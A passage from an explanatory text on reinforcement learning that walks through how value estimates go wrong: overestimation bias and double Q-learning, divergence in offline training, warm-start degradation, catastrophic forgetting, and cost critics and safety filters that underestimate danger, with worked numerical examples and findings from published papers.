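If the actions aren't equally good, double Q-learning can underestimate the value of the best one. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.5, and errors in Q₁ make it pick the worse one a fifth of the time. Even if Q₂ is perfectly accurate, the target averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 instead of 1.

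Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to DQN without training a second network. DQN already keeps an older copy of its weights for computing targets, so in Double DQN the current network picks the action and the older copy estimates that action's value. With all other settings unchanged, the median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% of a human tester's score to 114.7%. Double DQN's estimates were also much closer to the actual returns than DQN's were.

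Double DQN's second network is an older copy of the first, so the two share most of their errors. The original version refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps, and immediately after each refresh the networks are identical, which makes the method the same as ordinary Q-learning. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They also trained two Q-functions, each providing the other's training targets. When the two shared all but the last layer of a network, overestimation was lower than with Double DQN in 42 games and scores were higher in 47. Entirely separate networks reduced the estimates further, often below the true values.

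The version with the most accurate values on average didn't play best. Nagarajan and colleagues measured performance by averaging the middle half of the scores. On this measure, the version with shared layers beat Double DQN by 31%, and the version with separate networks beat it by 23%. Training the separate networks on separate data lowered their estimates further but made them play much worse. Each network then had less experience to learn from, which may have hurt play more than the reduction in bias helped.

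Actor-critic methods usually apply a different correction, known as clipped double Q-learning or twin critics. They train two critics and use the smaller estimate in the target, which amounts to subtracting a margin for uncertainty from their average. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a cautious estimate as the average of the two critics' estimates minus a multiple of half the gap between them. In all their experiments the multiple is 1, which gives the smaller estimate. For example, if the critics return 3 and 1, the cautious estimate is 2 − 1 = 1.

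For a single action with independent errors between −1 and 1, the smaller of two estimates has an average error of −1/3. When one critic also selects the action, the upward bias from selection nearly cancels this downward bias. In the five-action example, if Q₁ selects the action and the target uses the smaller estimate, the average error is −0.05. Fakoor and colleagues describe a softer rule that takes a weighted average of the smallest and largest estimates, so designers can choose how cautious to be.

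Like ensembles, both corrections depend on the critics making different mistakes. If Q₁ and Q₂ have identical errors, the average error in the example returns to 0.67 with either method. This is a risk for unrecorded actions, because two networks trained on the same data may well extend the same trend beyond it.

### When an update raises its own target

The bias in the table has a limit of 6, but in offline training, estimates sometimes reach the millions and keep growing. Fakoor and colleagues describe a feedback loop that causes this. Overestimating an unrecorded action raises the estimate for a recorded one. Because the same weights compute both estimates, the unrecorded action's estimate then rises too, which makes the next target higher still.

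*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* calls this self-excitation and derives a condition for when it happens. The condition uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update at one input changes the prediction at another. For a critic Q with weights θ, the kernel of inputs x and x* is

G(x*, x) = ∇Q(x*) · ∇Q(x)

where the gradient ∇Q(x) lists how much the prediction at x changes with each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a small training step raises the prediction at x by G(x, x) units, it raises the prediction at x* by G(x*, x) units.

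Take a single recorded state-action pair x, and let x* be the next state together with the action that the critic rates highest there. Write u for the gap between target and prediction:

u = r + γQ(x*) − Q(x)

An update with a small learning rate η adds ηu∇Q(x) to the weights. The prediction Q(x) rises by ηuG(x, x), and the target rises by γηuG(x*, x). The new gap is

u · [1 + η(γG(x*, x) − G(x, x))]

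An update meant to shrink the gap between the prediction and its target widens it if γG(x*, x) > G(x, x), because the target then rises by more than the prediction.

A critic with one weight shows this. Let Q = w × force in every state. The log contains a force of 1.0, the robot can apply forces from 0 to 1.2, and every reward is 0, so all true values are 0. The gradient is the force, so G(x, x) = 1, and G(x*, x) = 1.2 for a next action with force 1.2. With γ = 0.99, γG(x*, x) = 1.188, which is greater than G(x, x), so the gap grows.

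If w starts at 1, the prediction is 1 and the target is 1.188. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises the prediction to 1.019, but it also raises the target to 1.210, so the gap between them grows from 0.188 to 0.192. The gap doubles about every 37 updates, and after 1,000 updates it is more than a hundred million times its original size. With a discount factor below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, the same critic would converge to the correct value.

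This growth is upwards because the target uses the critic's highest estimate. If w starts at −1, the critic gives its highest estimate, 0, to a force of 0. The target is then 0, and training raises w towards the correct value. A positive error keeps growing because it gives the extreme action the highest estimate.

Double Q-learning and twin critics don't stop the growth in this example. If two critics both start with w = 1, each has a target of 1.188 times the other's weight, so both grow at the same rate as before. Taking the smaller of the two estimates, as twin critics do, doesn't help because both are growing. Computing the target from an older copy of the weights only delays the growth, since each new copy is larger than the last.

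Real datasets contain many pairs, and updating the estimate for one affects the targets of all the others. The paper collects the kernel values in a matrix, γG(X*, X) − G(X, X), where X is all recorded pairs and X* is the corresponding next pairs. The gaps grow without limit if this matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, meaning that some pattern of gaps across the dataset increases with every update. In experiments on simulated robots, runs with a higher γ had a positive largest eigenvalue and diverged. Within a run, the eigenvalue rose sharply when the estimates began to diverge.

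The required kernel values are common in ordinary ReLU networks because these networks extrapolate in straight lines, and a small change in a line's slope moves distant points much more than nearby ones. In a two-layer network with two inputs, an update at (0.1, 0.2) had about 4.5 times as much influence at (4, 4) as at (0.1, 0.2) itself. In the robot experiments, as the critics' values diverged, the critics also came to give their highest values to actions at the edge of the allowed range, so the next actions in their targets had unusually large kernel values.

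### A collapse predicted in advance

In the one-weight critic, the kernel stays constant and the growth is exponential. A deeper network can grow even faster because its kernel grows with its weights. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer network roughly quadruples both its output and its kernel. The larger the gap becomes, the faster it grows, which gives

du/dt = k u², and therefore 1/u = 1/u₀ − kt

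where u₀ is the starting gap and k is a constant. The inverse of the gap falls in a straight line and reaches zero after a finite time, at which point the gap itself is infinite.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* tests this on a toy problem. An agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01, with eight possible directions and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The researchers used plain gradient descent to train a two-layer network on a dataset of 100 random state-action pairs, then fitted a line to the inverse of the gap over steps 450 to 500. The line reached zero at step 605. When they continued training, the network's weights and outputs stopped being valid numbers at that same step.

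The match is striking, but the problem was small and the line came from late in the same run. The paper used a toy problem because the explosion on standard robot datasets happens too quickly to capture. On those datasets, it tested a different prediction, for the widely used Adam optimizer. Adam rescales updates so that each weight changes by about the same amount per step, however large the gradient is. In a diverging run, the weights therefore grow in proportion to time, and the output of a network with L layers grows as time to the power L. The critics had three layers, and their estimates grew cubically as predicted, increasing about eightfold each time the number of steps doubled.

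### Layer normalization with little data

If self-excitation comes from the influence of recorded inputs on distant ones, reducing that influence, as layer normalization does, should prevent it. The paper proves for two-layer networks that, as one input becomes more extreme, the kernel between it and a fixed input grows without limit in an ordinary network but stays bounded in one with layer normalization. The paper argues only informally that this makes the largest eigenvalue small enough to prevent self-excitation, but the experiments support the argument. Weight normalization also reduced the eigenvalue, though by less. Dropout and weight decay, two common ways to prevent overfitting, made little difference.

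The most demanding test used random samples of single steps from nine standard datasets, covering three simulated robots and three levels of data quality. In a complete episode, the next state of one step is the starting state of another, so training also adjusts the critic's values at that state. Sampling single steps breaks up the episodes, and with only 1% of the steps left, most next states appear nowhere else in the data. All the methods tested then diverged and scored about 50 to 150 points in total over the nine tasks, where an expert would score roughly 900.

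Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates of unrecorded actions, improved its total from about 50 to 300 points with layer normalization. TD3+BC, whose actor partly imitates the recorded actions, improved from about 70 to 228. Even 300 points is only a third of expert level. On the full datasets, layer normalization changed the scores very little. This fits the explanation, because the original methods already worked well there.

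Imitating the recorded actions can also prevent divergence, but it can hold the agent back when those actions are poor. In one large maze, a method with a weak imitation term learned a reasonable policy, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With a strong term, the values stayed stable, but the agent never got out of the maze because the recorded behaviour was too poor. With the weak term and layer normalization, it learned a good policy and kept it. Over six mazes, the average score rose from 29.6 to 73.1, and to 80.8 when training also sampled successful episodes more often.

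Another experiment added the usual safeguards one at a time, using 10% and 50% of the robot data. A slowly updated copy of the critic helped, and so did a second critic. Adding layer normalization then brought a further large improvement. So two-critic methods help somewhat in practice, even though they can't stop the growth in the one-weight example.

The theory leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that most practical methods use. It also assumes that, after some point in training, the kernel keeps the same proportions and the highest-rated actions stop changing. The researchers observed this in all their robot and maze tasks but can't explain it. The theory also doesn't cover online learning, where new experience keeps changing the kernel.

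### The deadly triad

Long before this work, researchers knew that value estimates can diverge when a method combines off-policy data, function approximation and bootstrapping. They call this combination the deadly triad. Function approximation means using a formula with shared weights, such as a neural network, instead of a table. The growth condition, γG(x*, x) > G(x, x), shows how each of the three contributes:

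- If the data come from the current policy, the next action resembles the recorded ones, so G(x*, x) is close to G(x, x) and the discount factor tips the balance towards convergence. In the one-weight example, a next action with force 1.0 would give 0.99, which is less than 1.
- In a table, updating one entry leaves all others unchanged, so G(x*, x) is 0.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is an observed return, which doesn't move when the weights change.

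Combining all three can cause divergence but doesn't always. DQN combines them and still learned to play many games well. In the paper's tests, linear critics diverged on Baird's counterexample, a small problem that is a standard example of the danger, but neural networks did not.

Van Hasselt and colleagues considered this kind of instability as an explanation for DQN's exploding estimates in Asterix and Wizard of Wor. They attributed the explosion to overestimation from the maximum instead, because Double DQN was much more stable with the same network and the same kind of data. The two explanations overlap, since the maximum also selects the extreme actions that make self-excitation likely. But an Atari agent chooses from a short list of buttons, so the network can't extrapolate to a stronger version of a button. That may be why a better way of evaluating the selected action helped so much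 in those games, while the robot critics, whose actions are continuous forces, needed a change to the network.

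## What happens when the agent cannot test its estimates?

An online agent tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates, and the results can correct its estimates. An agent that learns from a fixed log never sees those results.

Suppose that every entry in the corridor's table is correct except the one for going up from s3, which is 3 instead of 0.81. An online agent starts in s2 and goes down, which raises the entry for that move from 0.9 to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. In s3 it goes up, because the entry for going down is only 1. It receives no reward and lands back in s2, so the entry for going up becomes 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. Each further round trip multiplies the entry by 0.81. After six attempts it is 0.85, which is less than 1, so the agent goes down and collects the reward, having made 12 extra moves because of the error.

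An offline learner that starts with the same table and has only the operator's log never updates the entry for going up from s3, so its final policy moves between s2 and s3 forever. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for an altered environment, in which any action missing from the dataset ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. In that environment, going up from s3 gives a reward of 3, so nothing in the log contradicts the estimate.

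### Three datasets for one robot

To see how neural networks behave in this situation, Fujimoto and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper-v1. In each test, a behavioural agent controlled the robot and produced the data. An offline agent with its own random starting weights learned from those data without ever controlling the robot during training. The tests differed in where the data came from:

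| Test | Data for the offline agent |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps that a DDPG agent experienced while learning, with large random noise added to its actions (0.5, where 0.1 is usual) |
| Concurrent | The growing replay memory of a DDPG agent with the usual noise, while both agents trained side by side for 1 million steps |
| Imitation | 1 million steps from an expert, which was a fully trained DDPG agent |

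The researchers ran each test with five random seeds. For the imitation test, they trained 15 agents and used the best five as experts. They measured performance every 5,000 steps as the average reward over 10 episodes without noise. To check the critic, they took 100 state-action pairs from the stored data, let the current policy finish an episode from each, and compared the discounted returns with the critic's estimates.

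In all three tests, the offline agent performed much worse than the behavioural agent, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The estimates were highly unstable even with the final-buffer data, which were meant to cover a wide range of states and actions. In the imitation test, the estimates diverged quickly and the agent failed to learn the task.

The concurrent test is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that the data were too poor to learn from. Both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same replay memory as it grew. The behavioural agent learned to hop, and its value estimates stayed stable, but the offline agent did worse in every run. The agents differed only in their starting weights and in which one controlled the robot. If random differences in starting weights explained the gap, the offline agent should have done better in some runs.

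It matters which agent chooses the movements because each agent's critic makes its own errors. When the behavioural agent's critic overrates a movement, the agent tries it and the disappointing result enters the shared memory. But neither agent tries a movement that only the offline agent's critic overrates, so the memory contains nothing to correct that error.

The test doesn't show how much of the lost reward comes from unfamiliar actions and how much from unfamiliar states. Only unfamiliar actions can raise the critic's estimates during offline training, but unfamiliar states may also lower the agent's returns when it controls the robot during evaluation.

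Expert data didn't help because an expert rarely makes mistakes, so its log contains few examples of what happens after a bad action. The critic has to extrapolate the values of such actions, and the actor shifts towards the ones the critic overrates. The data were good enough to learn from, since a network that copied the recorded actions and ignored the rewards outperformed every other method in this test.

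DDPG doesn't always fail offline. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained it on 5,000 steps of completely random actions in two small problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. It learned both, because random actions cover most of what can happen in them.

### More data of the same kind

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, tested whether offline agents fail because they overfit small datasets, in which case more data should help. They trained agents with another actor-critic method, soft actor-critic, on different amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah-v2, a simulated two-legged runner, and compared the returns with the critic's estimates. The returns were negative while the estimates were huge and positive, and more data didn't close the gap.

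A larger log from the same expert contains more examples of the same actions. Training on it makes the critic more accurate for those actions but never directly reduces the error for the others, so the actor can still find an untried action with a high estimate. In the corridor, a million more episodes of an operator going down would leave the entry for going up from s3 at 3.

Training on different data can help, even if the data come from a worse policy. Kumar and colleagues found that an ordinary actor-critic method often did well on data from random actions but failed on data from a near-optimal policy. They attribute this to coverage, since no action is out-of-distribution when every action is equally likely.

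This explanation covers actions but not states. A robot that moves at random soon falls over, so its log contains few examples of fast running. Doing well on such data also requires less, because random behaviour is easy to beat. The final-buffer test shows that adding noise to a learning agent's actions doesn't guarantee enough coverage. The experiment on data size shows that a designer can't assume a larger log will fix the problem, but it used one algorithm and one robot, so it doesn't prove that more data never helps.

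### The price of finding out

Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even be useful when an agent learns online, because it leads the agent to places it knows little about. Many exploration methods overestimate on purpose, an approach called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The harm is small in a video game, where a bad guess loses a few points.

The same mechanism is dangerous when the overestimated action does harm. For example, the delivery robot's critic gives the top of a staircase a value of 0.7, when the true value is −5 and the crowded corridor is worth 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single fall lowers the estimate to 0.7 − 0.1 × 5.7 = 0.13, and the robot chooses the corridor from then on. But it has to fall down the stairs to get that correction, which is little use if the fall destroys the robot or injures someone.

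Trying actions also corrects underestimates less reliably than overestimates, because the agent may never try an action it underestimates and so never learn that it was good. DQN's occasional random actions address this problem, but they add risk because the agent takes them regardless of their estimated value.

### Skilled policies that get worse

One way to avoid the early mistakes is a warm start, in which the agent begins with a policy that already works and uses reinforcement learning to improve it. Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus (2022) found in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* that these policies often get much worse before they get better.

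In one experiment, researchers trained agents on four simulated robots using TD3, an actor-critic method with two critics, and stopped once each agent reached a set level of skill. They then copied the actor into a new agent with untrained critics, as if the policy had come from imitating a human. For 50,000 steps, the new agent followed the copied policy while its critics learned. In most runs, the reward dropped sharply as soon as the critics began to change the policy. Recovery took about 500,000 steps, while learning from scratch took about a million.

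To find the cause, Wexler and colleagues took a skilled HalfCheetah policy and compared each critic's estimate for the policy's own action with its estimates for the same action plus random noise. Since the policy is good, its own action should usually beat the noisy versions. The original critic, which had been trained on many good and bad actions, ranked the policy's action at the 95th percentile on average. The new critic ranked it at the 52nd, hardly better than chance. After 50,000 steps of nearly the same behaviour, the new critic's estimates didn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so it pushed the policy towards untried actions.

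Recovery is slow because the first updates are so large that the robot soon reaches unfamiliar states. The critic's estimates there are close to their random starting values, so they don't help the actor improve. The agent also has no examples of how to return to familiar states, so it has to learn the new region largely by trial and error.

The drop was smaller when the new agent also received the old critics or the old replay memory. Wexler and colleagues didn't see the same degradation with on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's recent actions. This fits the explanation, because those methods reinforce actions the agent has taken and don't search the critic for better ones. But PPO also ended with lower rewards.

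The paper's own remedy, Confidence Constrained Learning, combines imitating the original policy with learning from the critic. The critic has more influence when it ranks the agent's actions higher among noisy versions of those actions. The table shows rewards over a million steps in HalfCheetah, where the pretrained policy scored about 10,000 at the start.

| Training method | Lowest | Average | Highest |
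|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 from scratch | −577 | 7,479 | 11,171 |
| Warm start | −1,084 | 8,865 | 11,381 |
| Warm start with the remedy | 7,393 | 10,169 | 10,875 |

At its worst, the ordinary warm start scored lower than an agent that began with no skill. The remedy prevented most of the drop but slightly lowered the best result. With a weaker starting policy, which scored about 4,000, the remedy raised the lowest reward from −589 to 2,690 but reduced the average from 7,180 to 6,194. Every constraint the researchers tried had a similar trade-off.

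These figures measure reward in a simulator, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean an accident. A robot that stops moving, for example, scores badly but harms nobody. The result is still worrying for physical robots, because reward begins to drop when the agent stops following a tested policy and starts trying actions with unknown effects.

### Forgotten catastrophes

Even when a trial corrects an estimate, the correction may not last. A table keeps the corrected entry until the agent tries that action again, but a neural network can lose it while training on other data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that this forgetting can make an agent repeat its worst mistakes.

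In one simple example, Adventure Seeker, a player starts on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves about 0.01 left or right, with random noise, and receives a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end, it falls and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb until the edge is close and then step back. A DQN agent learned a good policy quickly, but with more training it switched to always moving right and fell off. It kept falling periodically for as long as it trained. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, DQN also eventually failed at a constant rate.

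An agent can forget a danger because it has learned to avoid it. Suppose the replay memory holds the last 10,000 steps. Once the agent has gone 10,000 steps without falling, the memory contains no falls, and nothing in training keeps the estimated value of the edge low. In the remaining data, higher positions earn more reward, and a network that extends this trend will give the edge a high value. The agent then has to fall again to relearn the danger.

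A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the agent loses the record of the penalty when the fall is dropped from its memory. Keeping all experience doesn't solve it either, because ten falls in a million steps make up only 0.001% of the data, and that share shrinks the longer the agent goes without falling. Lipton and colleagues also tried training on the catastrophes more often, but this did no better than ordinary DQN.

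A separate network, the fear model, worked better. It predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the warning distance. It learns from a permanent store of dangerous states and another of safe ones, drawing half of its examples from each. The agent multiplies the predicted probability by a constant λ and subtracts the result from its Q-learning target. In Adventure Seeker, with a warning distance of 5 steps, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a distance of 20 worked better, because 5 steps before a catastrophe the agent could no longer save the pole.

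In three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the fear model raised the reward. It also reduced the number of lost lives in Asteroids. In Seaquest, however, agents with the fear model lost lives at a similar rate to agents without it, despite earning more reward.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much fear can reduce the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is perfect, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the reduction is at most λε. For λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, that is only 0.01. But for λ = 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker, the limit with the same ε is 0.8, so the guarantee is weak.

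The fear model keeps the agent from forgetting what it has learned about catastrophes, but the agent still has to experience them to learn it. Someone also has to define in advance which states count as catastrophes.

### From offline to online training in 2025 and 2026

Many projects now train an agent offline first and then let it improve through online experience. Unlike in the warm start above, the agent usually keeps its critic as well as its policy. Researchers have found ways to limit the drop in performance at the switch to online training, but they haven't eliminated it, and the most reliable methods slow later learning.

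*Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as a process that "usually suffers from a catastrophic degraded performance" at the start. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this drop as a significant challenge and adds that the caution that protects an offline agent can prevent it from finding better behaviour online. Both are general descriptions of the field, not measurements.

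*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with IQL, which avoids evaluating untried actions, left the policy worse than before in almost all cases. This contradicts earlier studies that found improvements on standard datasets. In a longer run on Hopper, performance fell sharply, then recovered, and was above its starting level after a million steps, so whether fine-tuning appears to help can depend on when the researchers stop measuring. Cal-QL, a version of CQL designed for later fine-tuning, improved the policy in more cases than IQL did.

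Another approach gives the agent a better critic before it starts changing its policy. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a new value function and reports better performance in almost all environments after 300,000 online steps. The estimates also became more accurate in three environments, but the researchers chose those three because the method had helped there, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

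The broadest comparison comes from Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They combined 21 datasets with three offline algorithms, which gave 63 settings, and ran each experiment with 10 random seeds. They define the worst drop as

lowest return during fine-tuning − max(return of the pretrained policy, average return in the dataset)

If the pretrained policy scores 60, the dataset averages 50, and performance falls to 20 before it rises to 90, the drop is 20 − 60 = −40. But the measure also gives a drop of at least 70 points to a policy that starts at 10 with a dataset that averages 80, even if the policy never gets worse. It also doesn't reflect how long the agent performs badly.

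In 32 settings, the pretrained policy was clearly better than its data. Keeping the offline algorithm's penalties on unfamiliar actions reduced the early drop in performance but also limited later improvement. Collecting 5,000 steps of online experience before changing the agent worked better than keeping the penalties in 27 of the 32 settings. Keeping the penalties worked better in the other five, where the pretrained policy was already close to optimal.

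In 23 settings, the pretrained policy was clearly worse than its data, and discarding the old data was risky. In one example that Li and colleagues examined closely, the critic's training error on the old data exceeded 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its value estimates diverged. Mixing old and new data in equal parts kept the critic stable. In 13 of the 23 settings, also resetting the networks to random weights worked even better, although this erased everything the agent had learned offline.

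That ranking is based on how well the agents learned the task, so it can favour a method that starts with a period of random behaviour. In a simulator, this period only uses computing time. On a physical robot, the slower method with the smaller drop could be the better choice.

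## How does a wrong value estimate lead to an unsafe action?

An error in a value estimate can reduce a policy's reward without hurting anyone. Whether the error is dangerous depends on how the system uses the estimate. If a single critic predicts rewards and penalties together, an overestimate can make a dangerous action look like the best one, as with the delivery robot and the stairs. If a separate cost critic predicts harm, an underestimate can make a dangerous action look acceptable. If a safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out, an error in the filter can let a dangerous action through.

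Designers add cost critics and filters because a single value estimate combines harm with reward. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel and a penalty of 5 for each fall. A reckless route that delivers ten parcels and ends in one fall scores 5, while a careful route that delivers four parcels in the same time scores 4. Even with perfect estimates, the robot would choose the reckless route. A larger penalty would change its choice, but someone would have to find the right penalty for every kind of accident.

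### A budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from reward. Each step produces a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for every step a robot spends touching an obstacle. One critic estimates future reward, Q_r, and a cost critic estimates future cost, Q_c. The problem is then to

maximize E[Q_r(s,a)] subject to E[Q_c(s,a)] ≤ d

where d is the budget and the averages run over the states and actions that the policy produces. Because the budget applies to an average, it doesn't rule out serious accidents. A policy that costs nothing in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth averages 20, which is within a budget of 25.

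Noisy estimates can break even this weak limit. Suppose a state offers five actions, each with a true cost of 30, so none fits a budget of 25. The cost critic's errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. An action looks affordable if its error is below −5, which has a probability of 0.159. The probability that at least one of the five looks affordable is

1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 0.58

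With twenty actions, it would be 0.97. The lowest of the five estimates averages 24.2, which is already under the budget. (If all five estimates had the same error, the probability would be only 0.16.)

A cost critic also has to be more accurate than a reward critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, but the algorithm compares cost estimates with a fixed limit. If a cost critic underestimates the cost of every action by 10, all five actions seem to cost 20, and the agent may take any of them.

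A common way to enforce the budget is to penalize the agent for cost. The policy maximizes Q_r − λ(Q_c − d), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the estimated cost is above the budget and lowers it, though never below 0, while the estimate is under the budget. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ are called primal-dual methods.

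For example, suppose action A has a reward of 10 and a true cost of 30, and action B has a reward of 6 and a cost of 20. The agent picks the action with the highest reward minus a penalty weight times the estimated cost. The weight starts at 0 and can't go below it, and each update adds 0.02 times the estimated cost minus the budget of 25. With correct estimates, the weight rises by 0.1 per update while the agent uses A, and the agent switches to B after five updates, when the weight is 0.5. If the critic estimates A's cost at 26, the weight rises more slowly, but the agent still switches after 34 updates. If the estimate is 24, which is under the budget, the weight stays at 0 and the agent uses A forever.

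### Why cost estimates come out too low

The errors in the five-action example averaged zero, but in practice training tends to push cost estimates down, for the same reason that it pushes reward estimates up. When a policy exceeds its cost budget, training steers it towards actions with low estimated costs, which are more often the ones whose cost the critic underestimates. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states. Training favours low estimated costs most strongly while the agent is over budget, which is when accurate estimates matter most.

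Wu and colleagues measured the cost critic's error in SAC-Lag, a version of soft actor-critic that adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. They ran the current policy for 100 test episodes on simulated tasks and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the costs, and SAC-Lag often broke its constraint.

SAC-Lag reuses data from older policies, which increases a critic's errors. Most safe methods avoid this by learning only from the current policy's experience, as *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) points out. But they need far more trials, and each trial can cause harm. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates of two well-known constrained methods of this kind, CPO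 and PID Lagrangian, with true values measured over 1,000 episodes each. Both still consistently underestimated costs across several simulated environments.

An underestimate and a violation could occur together without one causing the other, so raising the estimates and checking whether violations fall gives stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues trained several cost critics and added a multiple of their disagreement to the average estimate. Without this addition, agents broke the constraint significantly more often, and on two tasks they never learned a policy within the budget. But in a task where costs were rare, even the raised estimate wasn't above the true cost early in training, because the critics had seen too few costs to learn from.

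Gao and colleagues raised the cost estimates only near known dangers. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts this extra cost to keep the critic's estimates close to the true value. In simulations of four navigation tasks and four running tasks, each with a cost budget of 25, MICE greatly reduced violations and earned about as much reward as other methods. It never exceeded the budget on the running tasks.

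Gao and colleagues tried adding a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to every estimate instead. This lowered the reward, and agents broke the constraint more often with 5 than with 3. So the increase has to distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. Like the fear model, MICE learns about a danger only after the agent has met it, although Gao and colleagues suggest filling its memory from existing records where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

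Offline learners have the same bias but can't correct it by trying actions. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also adds a margin for disagreement among cost critics, even though this leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains its cost critic to output at least a set minimum cost for unsafe and unfamiliar actions. Both methods risk rejecting some safe actions to avoid accepting an unsafe one.

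Wu and colleagues also tested their method on a real advertising platform, where the harm is financial. The system bids for advertising slots and tries to maximize what advertisers pay while giving each a promised return on investment. It could update its policy only once a week, using records of past bids. The test covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids over four weeks. In the last two weeks, the new method brought in the most payments but still broke the promised return in 18.2% and 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. The paper doesn't compare estimated with true costs on this platform, so the improvement could have causes other than better cost estimates.

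### Checking each action

Staying within a budget on average doesn't guarantee that the next action is safe. A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. The policy can be anything, including a human operator.

Many learned filters rely on a value function that measures safety instead of reward. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, which is positive if the state is safe and negative if a failure has occurred. The safety Bellman equation is

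V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}

where the maximum covers the next states that the available actions lead to. With γ close to 1, V(s) is roughly the smallest margin the system will ever have from now on if it does its best to stay safe. An ordinary return adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards the staircase, and the margin is its distance from the edge in metres. Take γ as practically 1. At 3 metres, the robot can still brake and stop at 2 metres. If it drives on to the 1-metre mark, it is going too fast to stop and will fall, which has a margin of −1. The values are then:

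| Position | Margin | Best next value | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 metre, too fast to stop | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 metres, stopped | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 metres, still able to brake | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The value is already negative at the 1-metre mark, before anything has gone wrong. If the policy's action at 3 metres is to keep driving, the filter brakes instead because the next value is −1.

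Now suppose the training data contain no falls, and a learned model predicts that a robot driving past the 1-metre mark ends up back in the corridor, in a state with a value of 2. The value at the 1-metre mark becomes min{1, 2} = 1, so the filter lets the robot drive on. By the time the robot reaches the mark, no action can prevent a fall.

As in Q-learning, the maximum in this equation selects the highest estimate, so it favours escapes that exist only because of an error. The minimum keeps every training target at or below the current margin, so the values can't grow without limit as reward estimates sometimes do. But a filter depends mainly on a value's sign, which a small error can change.

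### An escape that exists only in the model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this kind of error in filters for robots with cameras. These filters use a world model, a network trained on recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how each action changes the latent. The filter's value function learns entirely from these predictions.

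In their first example, a simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data don't show the car entering the rectangle. When the researchers gave the world model a series of actions that would take the car into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the rectangle is safe.

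The predicted picture after the jump looks ordinary, so checking whether the predicted state is familiar doesn't reveal the error. The step into that state is what's unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action, and use their disagreement, u, as a measure of uncertainty. Their filter, UNISafe, replaces the margin with

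min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. If the disagreement exceeds ε, the second term is negative and the step counts as a failure, however safe the predicted state looks. The safety Bellman equation then carries this warning back to earlier states, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot can't avoid an uncertain step. In the staircase example, the jump back to the corridor would count as a failure, and the value at the 1-metre mark would be negative again.

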